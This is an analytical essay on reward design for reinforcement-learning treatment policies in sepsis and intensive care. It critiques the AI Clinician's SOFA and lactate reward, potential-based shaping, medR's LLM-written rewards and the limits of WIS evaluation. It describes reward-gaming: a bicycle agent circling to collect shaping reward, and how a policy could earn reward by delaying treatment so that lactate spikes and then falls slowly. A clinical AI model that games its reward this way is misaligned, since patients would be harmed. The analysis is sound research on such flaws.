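The reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death, a difference of 30. A treatment that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point therefore raises the expected reward by 0.30, and dividing the other terms by 0.30 converts them to percentage points of survival. One SOFA point (0.125) is equivalent to about 0.4 percentage points. A lactate rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward by 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52, equivalent to about 5 percentage points.

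A lactate rise of 1 is penalised as much as a SOFA rise of 12 points, enough to take three organ systems from normal to the worst possible score. The penalty is the same whether lactate goes from 1 to 2 or from 9 to 10. It is hard to believe that any intensive care doctor would accept these penalties, and the paper does not argue for them. It gives reasons for the size of the intermediate rewards relative to the terminal one, but not for how SOFA and lactate should be weighted against each other.

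The penalty for an unchanged SOFA score has an odd effect of its own. Here are three patients with constant lactate.

| SOFA at four successive steps | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | −0.025, −0.025, −0.025 | −0.075 |
| 6, 10, 10, 6 | −0.5, −0.025, +0.5 | −0.025 |
| 6, 10, 8, 6 | −0.5, +0.25, +0.25 | 0 |

The stable patient gets the lowest total, even though the other two had worse organ failure for part of the time and ended no better off. For those two, the penalty for the rise and the reward for the fall cancel, and they avoid some of the penalties for staying the same. Discounting makes the early rise count for more than the later fall, but the second patient still gets a higher total than the first unless γ is below about 0.95. The paper doesn't give the value of γ.

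This is a small flaw in the design. The first two patients' rewards differ by 0.05, equivalent to less than 0.2 percentage points of survival. A patient whose score never changed in 72 hours would lose only about 0.4 in total.

The lactate term has a much larger fault. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in one step, then falls by 1 at each of the next four steps. The lactate rewards add up to

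$$-2\tanh(4) + 4\times 2\tanh(1) = -2.00 + 6.09 = +4.09$$

After twenty hours, the patient is back where he started, despite getting much worse in the first four, and the program has gained 4.09 in reward. It would gain the same amount by raising the chance of survival by nearly 14 percentage points. This happens because tanh reduces the penalty for one large rise in lactate far more than the rewards for several small falls. Without tanh, the penalties and rewards would cancel exactly, as the theorem behind potential-based shaping implies.

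The reverse course, a slow climb from 2 to 6 and a sudden fall back, totals −4.09. So two patients can have the same starting value, peak and final value, yet their totals can differ by more than 8, depending only on whether the rise or the fall was sudden. One could defend some difference, since a slow climb means more hours of poor circulation before the peak. But the formula rewards a slow recovery, which also means many hours of high lactate.

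The reward also depends on how often the hospital measures lactate. A steady fall from 6 to 2 over four steps earns 6.09 if the hospital measures lactate at every step. If it measures lactate only at the beginning and end, and the program carries the first value forward in between, the same fall earns 2.00. The program can't order blood tests, so it can't exploit this directly. But doctors probably test some kinds of patients more often than others, which would make those patients' treatment look better or worse for reasons unrelated to its effect.

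Tanh also doesn't fully achieve what the team wanted, because it caps the lactate reward for each step but not for the whole stay. If lactate falls from 12 to 2 in steps of 1, the rewards add up to 15.2, slightly more than the reward for surviving. A patient who recovered in this way and then died would finish with a total just above zero.

### Did the program learn to exploit this?

Nobody has shown that the program exploited the lactate loop. The arithmetic identifies which courses score well, but a program can pursue such a course only if its actions can produce it. This program controls fluids and vasopressors, so to gain reward from the loop it would need a choice of doses that tends to make lactate rise suddenly and then fall gradually.

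The formula could plausibly reward delayed treatment. If a patient in shock goes untreated for four hours, lactate may jump, then fall slowly once treatment starts. Prompt treatment that kept lactate at 2 throughout would earn nothing from the lactate term. The delay would therefore score higher, as long as it raised the risk of death by less than about 14 percentage points. Few doctors would accept that trade-off, and a reward based only on survival would always score the delay lower if it raised the risk of death at all.

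Q-learning could learn this without explicitly representing a loop. A steady recovery from a lactate of 6 can yield up to 6.09 in future reward, much more than a recovery from a lactate of 2, while an abrupt rise to 6 incurs a penalty of only 2.00. If most such patients recover, the network would therefore assign a fairly high value to the worse state, and that value would pass back to whatever treatment had led there.

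There are also reasons to expect a weak effect. Most lactate changes in the records were much smaller than the largest ones, and tanh is nearly a straight line for small changes, so the penalties for rises and the rewards for falls nearly cancel. Patients whose lactate jumps by 4 in four hours also die often, which adds the −15 penalty for death. Raghu and colleagues clipped the network's target values at ±20, which limits how much reward the program can count beyond the reward for survival.

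The published charts can't show whether the network tended to delay treatment when lactate was still low, because they pool all the steps in each SOFA group. The network recommends vasopressors sparingly, much as the doctors did, but a network that gained reward by delaying treatment might do the same. A direct test would be to retrain the network without the tanh, or with the lactate weight cut to a tenth, and see which recommendations changed.

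### What later teams changed

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and Singh, 2018) kept the formula, the weights and the stated reasons. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) replaced the penalty for an unchanged SOFA score with a penalty on the score itself, in a system that covers the first day of sepsis in two-hour steps. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) dropped lactate and kept only the change in SOFA.

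Researchers have also used the reward for treatments other than fluids and vasopressors. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used Wu and colleagues' algorithm to choose targets for blood pressure and temperature. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewarded falls in SOFA in a study of heparin doses for sepsis after surgery. For sepsis, *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) still used the original formula, training a policy partly on simulated patients.

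The fifth column of the table converts one SOFA point into percentage points of survival, by the same arithmetic as above.

| Study | Reward per point of SOFA rise | Other intermediate terms | Terminal reward | One SOFA point in survival | Reason given for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues, 2017 and 2018 | −0.125 | −0.025 if SOFA unchanged; −2 × tanh of lactate change | ±15 | 0.4 | Keep them below the terminal reward |
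| Wang and colleagues | −1 | −0.1 × SOFA; −2 × tanh of lactate change | ±25 | 2.0 | Tried several; no results shown |
| Wu and colleagues | −0.6 | None | ±24 | 1.3 | Taken from earlier work |
| Zhang and colleagues | −0.3 | None | ±50 | 0.3 | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Not stated | Same as in 2017 | Not stated | Unknown | Clinicians chose them |
| Liu and colleagues | −1 | None | −15 at death | 6.7 | Form follows earlier studies |

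The value of a SOFA point differs more than twentyfold between Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. Their patients also differ, so the right values needn't be identical, but neither team gives that as the reason. Of the six papers that weight their reward terms, counting both by Raghu, none reports results for other weights. Xu and colleagues report that clinicians set their weights, which is better than relying on habit, but they don't publish the weights, so readers can't check what trade-offs those clinicians accepted.

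Zhang and colleagues justify using SOFA instead of lactate by citing a study of injured patients in which SOFA on admission distinguished survivors from those who died and lactate did not. That supports SOFA as a predictor on arrival. To justify rewarding a change in SOFA, they would also need evidence that a treatment which lowers the score by a point makes death less likely.

Some of the changes remove faults. Wang and colleagues penalise the SOFA score itself, so a patient at 6, 10, 10, 6 now totals −2.6, which is worse than the −1.8 for a stable patient at 6, 6, 6, 6. The penalty also can't make an early death preferable to a long illness, because it comes to at most 28.8 over the twelve steps of a day, and the rewards for survival and death differ by 50. Their lactate term is harder to judge because, as printed, it subtracts the new lactate value from itself and is always zero. This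 is presumably a misprint for the 2017 term, in which case the lactate loop remains and still yields a reward of 4.09.

Wu and colleagues' version has no loop, but like any reward based only on change, it doesn't depend on how long a patient's score stays bad. They list the narrowness of their reward as a limitation and plan to design a better one with expert advice.

Liu and colleagues object to SOFA's stepped scoring. Platelet counts of 149 and 102 both score 1 point, while 99 scores 2, so a fall from 149 to 102 brings no penalty but a further fall to 99 does. This is a problem for any reward given every few hours, since a patient can improve or worsen considerably without crossing a threshold. They replaced the steps with smooth curves, so that small changes in a measurement produce small changes in the reward. Smoothing does not settle how much a SOFA point should count relative to a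 death.

### What the later scores mean

Because these rewards mix markers with survival, the policies' scores are hard to interpret. In the 2018 study by Raghu and colleagues, doctors' care scored 9.90 on average. A blended policy scored highest, using the learned policy for patients with medium SOFA scores and the doctors' policy for everyone else. It scored 12.1 under a version of WIS and 12.8 under a doubly robust estimator. A third estimator, based on a fitted model, gave every policy about 9.3.

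The gain of 2.2 to 2.9 could come from lactate just as well as from survival. If it came entirely from survival, the blend would prevent more than half of all deaths in the cohort. But a lactate fall of 4 mmol/L earns a reward of 3.86 if it takes two steps and 6.09 if it takes four, so slowing the fall from two steps to four would add 2.2 without saving anyone. The published scores don't distinguish this from a real benefit.

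Wang, Wu, Zhang, Xu and their colleagues all tried to get round the problem by converting scores into survival rates. They grouped past patients by predicted return, calculated each group's survival rate, and looked up the rate that matched the new policy's score. This assumes that a point of return has the same relation to survival wherever it comes from. If a policy scores higher only because lactate falls more slowly, the conversion still gives it a higher estimated survival rate.

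Wang and colleagues' network almost certainly overestimates the value of its own policy. They report a value of 52.47 for the policy and 13.19 for the doctors, and convert these into survival rates of 84.4% and 81.3%. At 84.4% survival, the terminal reward of ±25 averages about 17, so the intermediate rewards would have to add another 35 per patient. Even a patient whose SOFA fell from 10 to 0 and whose lactate fell from 6 to 1 within the day would earn less than 20 from them. The extra 3.1 percentage points of survival also account for only about 1.6 of the reported 39-point gain in value.

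In the brain injury study, by contrast, the reported survival gain is larger than the gain in return would suggest. Zhang and colleagues report a return of 28.98 for their policy against 27.09 for doctors, and survival of 88.0% against 81.1%. With a terminal reward of ±50 and their discount factor of 0.99, a gain of 1.9 in return could correspond to an increase in survival of at most about 3 percentage points, unless organ function got much worse. They report an increase of about 7 points. The confidence interval for the doctors' return, 24.6 to 29.6, also includes the policy's return.

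Wu and colleagues estimate 97.8% survival under their policy, compared with 83.3% under doctors. The policy would have to prevent almost seven in eight deaths by adjusting two treatments, which seems about as implausible as the 1% mortality implied by the AI Clinician's score.

Xu and colleagues found that, among patients treated by doctors, those with higher expected returns died less often, and they take this to validate the intermediate rewards. But the return includes the terminal reward, which is positive for survivors and negative for those who died, so it would be linked to mortality even if the SOFA and lactate terms were random numbers. A fairer test would leave out the terminal reward and check whether the remaining rewards still predict death. Their main estimate, 14.25% mortality under their policy, also lies outside its own printed 95% interval of 14.6% to 17.5%.

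A cleaner approach is to train on one reward and evaluate on another. In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) trained a baseline policy with intermediate rewards based on SOFA and a final reward of ±15, following Raghu and colleagues. They then scored every policy by WIS, using only +1 for survival and −1 for death. WIS has its usual weaknesses, but a policy can't raise this score merely by improving blood test results.

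Sukovic and Radanovic also trained a policy without the SOFA rewards or the reward for survival. It earned a reward when a judge program, trained on doctors' actual treatment decisions, ranked its choice of treatment above the baseline's. They describe this policy as still competitive with the others on the survival-only score. Either imitating doctors is about as good as optimising the SOFA-based reward, or WIS on these records is too imprecise to show the difference.

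## Rewarding only improvement: potential-based shaping and the medR experiment

The lactate loop in Raghu and colleagues' sepsis reward has a known fix that predates all the clinical systems. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. A year earlier, an extra reward had caused trouble when Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

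### The theorem and its proof

The designer gives every state a score, Φ(s), known as its potential. It can be any function of the state, such as the SOFA score with a minus sign in front, so that healthier patients have a higher potential. Each time a patient moves from state s to state s′, the program gets an extra reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved that adding this extra reward, a method called potential-based shaping, does not change which policies are best. The guarantee holds for any Φ, even a poorly chosen one.

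The core of the proof is a sum. Over a record with three steps, the extra rewards, discounted as usual, are

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Everything between the first state and the last cancels, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For a record of T steps,

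$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

No treatment can change Φ(s₀), because the patient was already in that state when the program made its first choice. If Φ is also zero in the final state, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever happens in between. The same argument works from any later state, so every Q-value shifts by an amount that depends on the state but not on the treatment:

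$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

All 25 dose combinations in a given state lose the same amount, so the best one stays the best. Klassen (2016) adds, in slides on the theorem titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the shift is the same for every policy. A policy that is nearly optimal under one reward is therefore nearly optimal under the other.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward changes the best policy in some possible environment, so a designer who doesn't know how states follow one another can't be sure it is safe. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result by showing that it holds even for a much smaller set of possible environments. Another kind of reward may still do no harm in a particular hospital, but the designer would need to know a lot about how patients there respond to treatment to be sure.

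### Why the lactate term fails

Riachi and colleagues point out that the intermediate rewards used by Raghu's team do not have the required form. Ignoring the discount, a potential-based reward must give the same total for a fall in lactate from 6 to 2 whether it takes one step or four. The tanh term for lactate gives about three times as much for four small falls as for one large one, so no potential can produce it.

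Raghu and colleagues could have applied tanh to the lactate level instead of the change, for example with Φ = −2 tanh(lactate/4). This would have limited the effect of extreme lactate values without creating the loop. A sudden rise from 2 to 6 would subtract 0.89 from the reward, and the return to 2 would add 0.89 in total, however many steps it took. Because the potential never falls below −2, the total gain over a stay would also be limited, which it is not under the original formula.

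With discounting, a single round trip can leave a small remainder because later rewards count for less. The rest of the record cancels this remainder as long as the designer uses the form of the shaping reward that includes γ.

### The last step of the record

The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero in a task that never ends, but hospital records end in many different states. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) covers tasks that end, for which the potential must be zero in every terminal state. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the course notes *Reward Shaping* give an equivalent correction, which is to subtract the potential of the last state from the final reward. With this correction, the potential may also change over time.

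Rewards for a change in SOFA usually lack it. Wu and colleagues, for example, gave 0.6 for each point of improvement, +24 for survival and −24 for death. Suppose their program must choose between two treatments for a patient who arrives with a score of 8. The figures below are invented and ignore the discount.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 90% | 88% |
| Average SOFA at the last step | 5 | 3 |
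| Expected reward for survival | 19.20 | 18.24 |
| Reward for the change in SOFA | 1.80 | 3.00 |
| Total | 21.00 | 21.24 |
| Correction at the last step | 3.00 | 1.80 |
| Corrected total | 24.00 | 23.04 |

Without the correction, the program selects treatment B, which saves fewer patients but leaves the survivors with better scores. The correction makes it select treatment A, as it would if survival were the only reward. A designer could defend the uncorrected version because survivors with less organ failure are better off, but would have to justify how much survival it trades for better scores.

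### Faster learning towards the same goal

A potential can help with credit assignment without changing the goal. Riachi and colleagues suggest basing it on the estimated risk of death. With ±100 for survival and death, a state in which 10% of patients die has an expected value of about 80, and one in which 30% die has a value of about 40. If a delay in treatment moves a patient from the first state to the second, the program immediately gets 0.99 × 40 − 80, or about −40. Under a survival-only reward, it would get zero at that step and have to estimate the damage from later results. If the potential matched the true value of every state, the program would need to look only one step ahead.

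Ng and colleagues tested potentials in grid worlds, where a program has to reach the opposite corner of a board, and found that good ones made learning much faster. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts from Q-values based on the potential. A good potential therefore only speeds up learning, as a good first guess at the Q-values would.

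A good first guess matters less when a program can reprocess the same records until its estimates stop changing. The theorem applies to the AI Clinician's estimated model as well as to real patients, so adding a correct potential would have produced the same policy, apart from ties. That policy would still have included some treatments that only a handful of patients had received and survived. Neural networks can benefit more from shaping because they rarely reach an exact solution, but the guarantee does not fix a shortage of data.

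Potential-based shaping also does not account for outcomes that a survival reward leaves out. In the earlier example, the man and the woman both survived, but only she needed dialysis. Because they started in the same state, shaping would subtract the same Φ(s₀) from both returns, so the returns would still be equal.

### Time spent in organ failure

A reward for changes in SOFA barely depends on how long a patient spends in organ failure, and the small effect of duration can be calculated from the telescoping sum.

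Two hypothetical patients both start and finish a 72-hour record with a SOFA score of 6. One patient's score stays at 6 throughout. The other's rises to 12 in the first four hours, stays there until hour 68 and then returns to 6. Before discounting, the changes in score add up to zero for both patients.

Discounting makes a small difference if the designer rewards the plain change Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t), as most of the sepsis studies did, without the γ inside. The sum is then

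$$\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

The last term includes the time in between, but with γ = 0.99 it counts each step at only 1% of its potential. The second patient's total reward is 0.94 SOFA points lower than the first's. Almost three days with six extra SOFA points therefore reduce the total by about as much as finishing the record one point higher. In the strict form, the difference between the two patients is zero.

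A penalty on the level does count that time. At the 0.1 per point that Wang and colleagues used, the second patient would lose an extra 10.2 over the 17 four-hour readings at 12. With their terminal reward of ±25, that equals a drop of about 20 percentage points in the probability of survival. Their records cover only one day, so the totals are smaller, but the penalty still changes the goal.

Some change of goal may be desirable, because patients care about days on a ventilator or dialysis. A designer who wants those days to count has to give up the guarantee. But Riachi and colleagues describe how penalising the level of the SOFA score can also lead a program to undertreat the sickest patients, because in the records their aggressive treatment coincides with large penalties.

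### How medR builds its reward

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, built a clinical reward around a potential and had language models write it. Xu and Perera had already worked on medDreamer, which used the older SOFA and lactate formula. The new system, medR, has no reward for survival and no penalty for death. At each hourly step, the program receives

$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1)-\Phi(s_t,t)-\lambda\,C(a_t)$$

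Here C is the cost of the treatment, which rises with the dose, and λ sets how much that cost matters. The potential is

$$\Phi(s_t,t)=\delta(t)\sum_f \omega_f\,S_f\,U_f$$

For each measurement f, S measures how close the patient's value is to a healthy one, U is a weight that shrinks as the value gets older, and ω sets the measurement's importance. The factor δ(t) shrinks the whole potential as the record goes on.

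Xu and colleagues print a sample reward for sepsis that illustrates these parts. A mean arterial pressure of 75 mmHg gets the full score, as does any lactate up to 1.6 mmol/L. SOFA, urine output, heart rate and blood acidity also count. A value six hours old gets a weight of 37%, and one twelve hours old gets 14%. The potential halves every 48 hours. Vasopressor and fluid each reduce the reward by up to 0.25 an hour, depending on the dose level. The paper prints one sample for each of its three tasks. All three use functions or variables that the code never defines, so they would not run as printed, and the working versions may differ.

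The weight for old values makes sense as a measure of uncertainty, but it lowers the potential even when the patient is well. If doctors stop testing a recovering patient's lactate because it has been normal all day, lactate's contribution to the potential shrinks, and the program receives a penalty.

A language model first sees summary statistics for every measurement, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and with treatment. It picks seven. Xu and colleagues repeat this several times, keep the measurements chosen in at least 60% of runs and have clinicians check them. The model then writes 20 candidate reward functions in Python. Three correlations, calculated on past records, decide between them:

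- *Survival:* how well a record's total reward tracks survival and a stable SOFA score.
- *Confidence:* whether records with fresher measurements get higher totals.
- *Competence:* whether the total tracks improvement in the patient's measurements minus the dose given.

The team keeps the candidate with the best balance of the three. This process doesn't require a trained policy, because each correlation is computed from data on patients whom doctors treated.

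The survival measure gives each patient 1 for surviving, plus the share of hours in which SOFA is less than 2 points from its value on admission. The text describes this as checking for an increase in SOFA, but the printed formula uses the absolute difference. A survivor who is admitted with a SOFA of 10 and stays there therefore gets the maximum of 2, while a survivor who improves from 10 to 4 loses credit for every hour at 4.

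### What the program gains by treating someone

Xu and colleagues say openly that they are not using the theorem for its original purpose. Policy invariance is only useful if the underlying reward already describes good care, and they don't think mortality does. They wanted the potential to define the goal. But the terms still telescope, as their own appendix proves, and the total for a record is

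$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T,T)-\Phi(s_0,0)-\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t C(a_t)$$

A policy can change the total reward only through the last state, the length of the record and the treatment cost. If Xu and colleagues had set the final potential to zero, as the theorem requires, only the cost would remain, and the best policy would be never to treat anyone. So medR works as a treatment reward only because it breaks that requirement. In a second proof, they sum the potential terms to infinity. With a bounded potential, that sum is −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so there is again nothing to gain from treatment.

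The formula doesn't support the paper's claim that the time decay forces the program to stabilise patients early. The sums below are for four invented patients who all start with a health score (the potential before the time decay) of 0.3. They use the sample's 48-hour half-life and the paper's discount of 0.99.

| Course | Hour the record ends | Health score at the end | Total before treatment cost |
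|---|---|---|---|
| Improves at hour 6 and stays well | 72 | 0.9 | −0.15 |
| Stays ill, then improves at hour 71 | 72 | 0.9 | −0.15 |
| Never improves | 72 | 0.3 | −0.25 |
| Dies | 30 | 0.5 | −0.06 |

The first two patients get the same total, although one of them was ill for almost three days. Early recovery brings a large reward at hour 6, but this is then cancelled hour by hour as the potential shrinks. The decay favours records that end sooner. In the sepsis task, records run from 24 hours before diagnosis to 48 hours after it, so a record can end early only if the patient leaves or dies.

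The patient who dies gets the highest total of the four, because the potential has decayed less by hour 30 than by hour 72 and the reward has no term for death. Dying patients often have a final score below 0.5, but in this example any final score above about 0.32 would still give the patient who dies a higher total than the two who recovered.

The treatment penalty makes this problem worse. Recovery earns only 0.10 more than never improving, and the lowest vasopressor dose in the sample reward subtracts 0.0625 an hour, so two hours of it early in the record subtract more than the whole recovery adds. SOFA also rises when doctors start the drug, which lowers the potential.

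The trained policies were probably less extreme than this arithmetic suggests. For sepsis, Xu and colleagues used a learning method that restricts the policy to treatments doctors were reasonably likely to choose. Among survivors, the policy agreed with doctors on the vasopressor level 78% of the time. That agreement doesn't rule out serious undertreatment. In the AI Clinician's test data, doctors had patients on vasopressors only 17% of the time, so a policy of never giving them would have agreed with doctors 83% of the time.

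### Comparing the rewards

Unlike most earlier teams, Xu and colleagues trained policies with several rewards on the same patients. They used data on 7,501 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III; 2,168 on mechanical ventilators from a database covering many American hospitals; and 857 on continuous dialysis in Amsterdam. The policies chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, three ventilator settings and the intensity of dialysis.

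The outcome-only reward was +100 for leaving intensive care alive and −100 for dying there. Xu and colleagues preferred this to survival at 90 days because they thought a program should not be penalised for deaths long after discharge. The process-only reward used markers (SOFA for sepsis), and the combined reward used both the outcome and the markers. The table gives WIS scores (higher is better) with 95% intervals and, for sepsis patients who survived, the share of hours in which the policy chose exactly the treatment their doctors had given.

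| Training reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis | Sepsis: agreement among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (doctors' treatment) | −54.5 (−55.5 to −53.5) | −56.9 (−57.3 to −56.6) | −87.6 (−92.5 to −82.8) | – |
| Outcome only | −45.3 (−46.5 to −44.0) | −31.1 (−32.9 to −29.2) | −35.0 (−51.3 to −17.4) | 25.4% |
| Process only | −13.1 (−14.0 to −12.2) | −25.0 (−26.5 to −23.6) | −39.0 (−51.8 to −26.1) | 27.5% |
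| Combined | −17.7 (−18.9 to −16.6) | −24.3 (−25.6 to −23.2) | −35.6 (−51.8 to −19.9) | 27.5% |
| medR, written by GPT-4 | −12.4 (−13.1 to −11.6) | −19.0 (−20.8 to −17.1) | −34.7 (−52.7 to −16.5) | 27.7% |

For sepsis, the outcome-only policy scores far worse than the others, and Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding stabilisation gives a more reliable signal than rewarding survival. To compare all the policies on one scale, the team had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, write a separate reward and scored every policy with it, so the scores are not survival rates. Using a reward that none of the policies had trained on was sensible, but the paper doesn't print it, so readers can't tell how much of a score comes from deaths and how much from blood pressure or lactate.

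If the scoring reward mostly measures physiology, a policy trained on physiology will do better on it than one trained on survival. There is some sign of this in the sepsis results, where adding survival to the process reward lowered the score from −13.1 to −17.7. That would be surprising if the scoring reward mainly counted deaths. The outcome-only policy may still be worse for patients, because the credit-assignment problem is real, but these scores can't establish it. Sukovic and Radanovic's survival-only scoring would have been a better test.

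Rewards written by language models also vary widely. Xu and colleagues asked two models to write a sepsis reward in a single attempt, without the structure of medR. The policy trained on GPT-5's reward scored −28.7, and the one trained on Qwen3-Max's scored −15.2. The choice of model could matter as much for scoring as for training, so a different judge might rank the policies differently.

The weakness of WIS also applies here. The policy test set had only about 750 sepsis patients, with a decision every hour. The policies matched the doctors' exact choice in roughly a quarter of hours, so very few whole records can have matched. The team wrongly calls WIS unbiased and gives no effective sample size. The narrow intervals don't resolve the problem, since they come from resampling the same patients.

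The reported percentages overstate medR's advantage. Xu and colleagues report scores 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% higher than the doctors' in the three tasks, but these are percentages of a negative number on a scale with no natural zero. For sepsis, medR's interval overlaps that of the plain SOFA reward. For dialysis, the intervals of all the trained policies overlap almost completely, and the outcome-only policy scored within 0.3 of the best version of medR and above a second version written by a smaller language model. The clearest gain is in ventilation, where medR beat all three conventional rewards, though its interval overlaps that of a policy trained on rewards that a language model assigned directly to individual steps.

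The agreement figures add little, because a policy that copied the doctors perfectly would score 100% without saving any more patients than they did. In sepsis, the gap of about two percentage points between outcome-only and process-only training is larger than the variation between training runs, but in the other two tasks the gap is within that variation. Agreement among all sepsis patients also rose, from 24.0% to 25.8%, so the process reward made the policy slightly more like the doctors in general.

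### Stable patients and hidden decline

One of Xu and colleagues' two criticisms of conventional rewards is that a program trained on combined rewards learns to collect bonuses by keeping patients in a safe state without improving them. This is a reasonable concern about any reward that gives a bonus for every hour in a normal range. Their evidence is that combined rewards do well on the survival correlation and badly on the competence correlation. But both correlations describe records of patients treated by doctors, so they can't be used to tell what a trained program would do, and the paper gives no example of a policy behaving this way.

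The team also cites low WIS scores for combined rewards in ventilation and dialysis. In ventilation, the combined reward scored slightly higher than the process-only reward and clearly higher than the outcome-only one. In dialysis, it scored within 1 point of medR. The survival measure used to select medR's reward assigns the maximum score to patients whose SOFA score never changes.

The competence correlation is also biased towards medR, because it compares each reward with the improvement in a health score minus a penalty for the dose, and medR's reward is calculated in nearly the same way. When Xu and colleagues removed the potential from medR, the survival correlation for sepsis fell from 0.68 to 0.44, which they take as proof that the potential is essential. Because the sum of the potential terms depends on the last state, the result may largely reflect that patients with bad final measurements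 tend to die. That makes the total a useful predictor of survival, but a treatment can improve the final measurements without improving survival.

The other claim is that without a penalty for treatment, policies learn to give aggressive doses that mask a patient's decline. Vasopressors can mask decline because they raise blood pressure whether or not the underlying illness is improving. Xu and colleagues found that policies trained on conventional rewards tended to give higher doses than those trained on medR. But medR penalises every dose, so we would expect lower doses whether the extra treatment was harmful, useless or necessary. They didn't test the claim, which would have required removing only the treatment penalty, retraining the policy and checking whether patients' measurements improved while their later outcomes got worse.

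A safer version of medR would need few changes. It could give +100 for survival and −100 for death, set the potential to zero at the end of each episode and keep the treatment penalty. The potential would then help the program learn without changing its goal, and the penalty would be an explicit trade-off that doctors could discuss. At the sample's rate, 32 hours of the lowest vasopressor dose would carry the same penalty as a one-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival.

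## Same data, different reward: comparisons in sepsis

Xu and colleagues' comparison for medR depended on a scoring reward that readers can't inspect. Other sepsis teams have also changed the reward while keeping the patients and the learning method fixed, and it is easier to see what their scores measure.

### A penalty for low blood pressure

Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri (2023), in *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, compared two versions of a system modelled on the AI Clinician that differed only in their reward. Both used 20,496 stays from MIMIC-III and kept the AI Clinician's terminal reward of ±100. The second also subtracted one point for every mmHg by which mean arterial pressure fell below 65, the target in sepsis guidelines. One step at 55 mmHg therefore lost 10 points, the same as the expected loss from a drop of 5 percentage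 points in the chance of survival.

The penalty changed the recommended doses. For patients with low pressure, the survival-only policy recommended no fluid 5.5% of the time and the pressure policy 27.8%. Vasopressor doses above 0.20 µg/kg/min rose from 21% of recommendations to 37%, while doses between 0.08 and 0.20 fell from 39% to 14%. Doctors gave these patients no vasopressor 67% of the time. A large dose of vasopressor is the quickest way to raise blood pressure, so the shift to high doses is roughly what one would expect from the penalty, whether or not it helps patients.

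Drudi and colleagues conclude that the pressure policy is better because the lower confidence limit of its WIS score was 88.64, against 86.01 for the survival-only policy. Each policy was scored under its own reward, which usually makes such a comparison meaningless, but this one is slightly more informative because the penalty can only lower a score. Without the penalty, the pressure policy would score at least 88.64, so it would also beat the survival-only policy on survival.

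But policy iteration had already found the best policy for survival in the estimated model. Either the model describes the test patients poorly or WIS is too noisy to distinguish the two policies. If the model is poor, the team's view could still be right, since a penalty on blood pressure might correct for errors caused by building the model from too few patients.

The scores are so high that noise is the more likely explanation. The paper doesn't give the discount factor. If it was 0.99 and the records averaged about 14 steps, as for the AI Clinician, a policy under which nobody died would score about 87. Both lower limits are close to or above that figure, so the gap between them can't show which policy saves more patients.

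### Seven formulas and seven death rates

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, trained policies with seven rewards on 14,012 MIMIC-III patients, of whom 14.5% died. Every reward was a weighted sum of changes in markers, each passed through tanh, with no term for survival. The markers came in three pairs:

- SOFA and quick SOFA, a short bedside version of the score
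- mean arterial pressure and lactate
- the oxygen pressure in arterial blood and prothrombin time, which measures how slowly blood clots

Yu and Huang chose the last pair because they were the most important predictors of death in a tree-based model. They set the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from doctors' choices.

| Markers in the reward | Estimated mortality |
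|---|---|
| SOFA pair | 14.5% |
| Pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Oxygen and clotting | 14.7% |
| SOFA pair, pressure and lactate | 14.1% |
| SOFA pair, oxygen and clotting | 13.9% |
| Pressure, lactate, oxygen and clotting | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Doctors' treatment | 14.5% |

If these estimates were right, the choice of formula would change the outcome for 59 patients in every 1,000. The reported margins of error are only ±0.4 to ±0.6 percentage points because they cover only the uncertainty that remains once a formula has been chosen. Anyone who had tried only one of the seven formulas would have reported a similarly narrow interval, but the estimate could have been anything from a clear benefit to a clear harm, depending on the formula.

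The pattern is also hard to explain medically. The policy trained with pressure and lactate alone had the worst result, the one trained with oxygen and clotting did no better than doctors, and the one trained with all four measures had the best. Yu and Huang take this to confirm that oxygen and clotting matter. Yet all seven policies most often chose medium doses of both treatments, so some of the difference in their results probably comes from how they were scored rather than how they treated patients.

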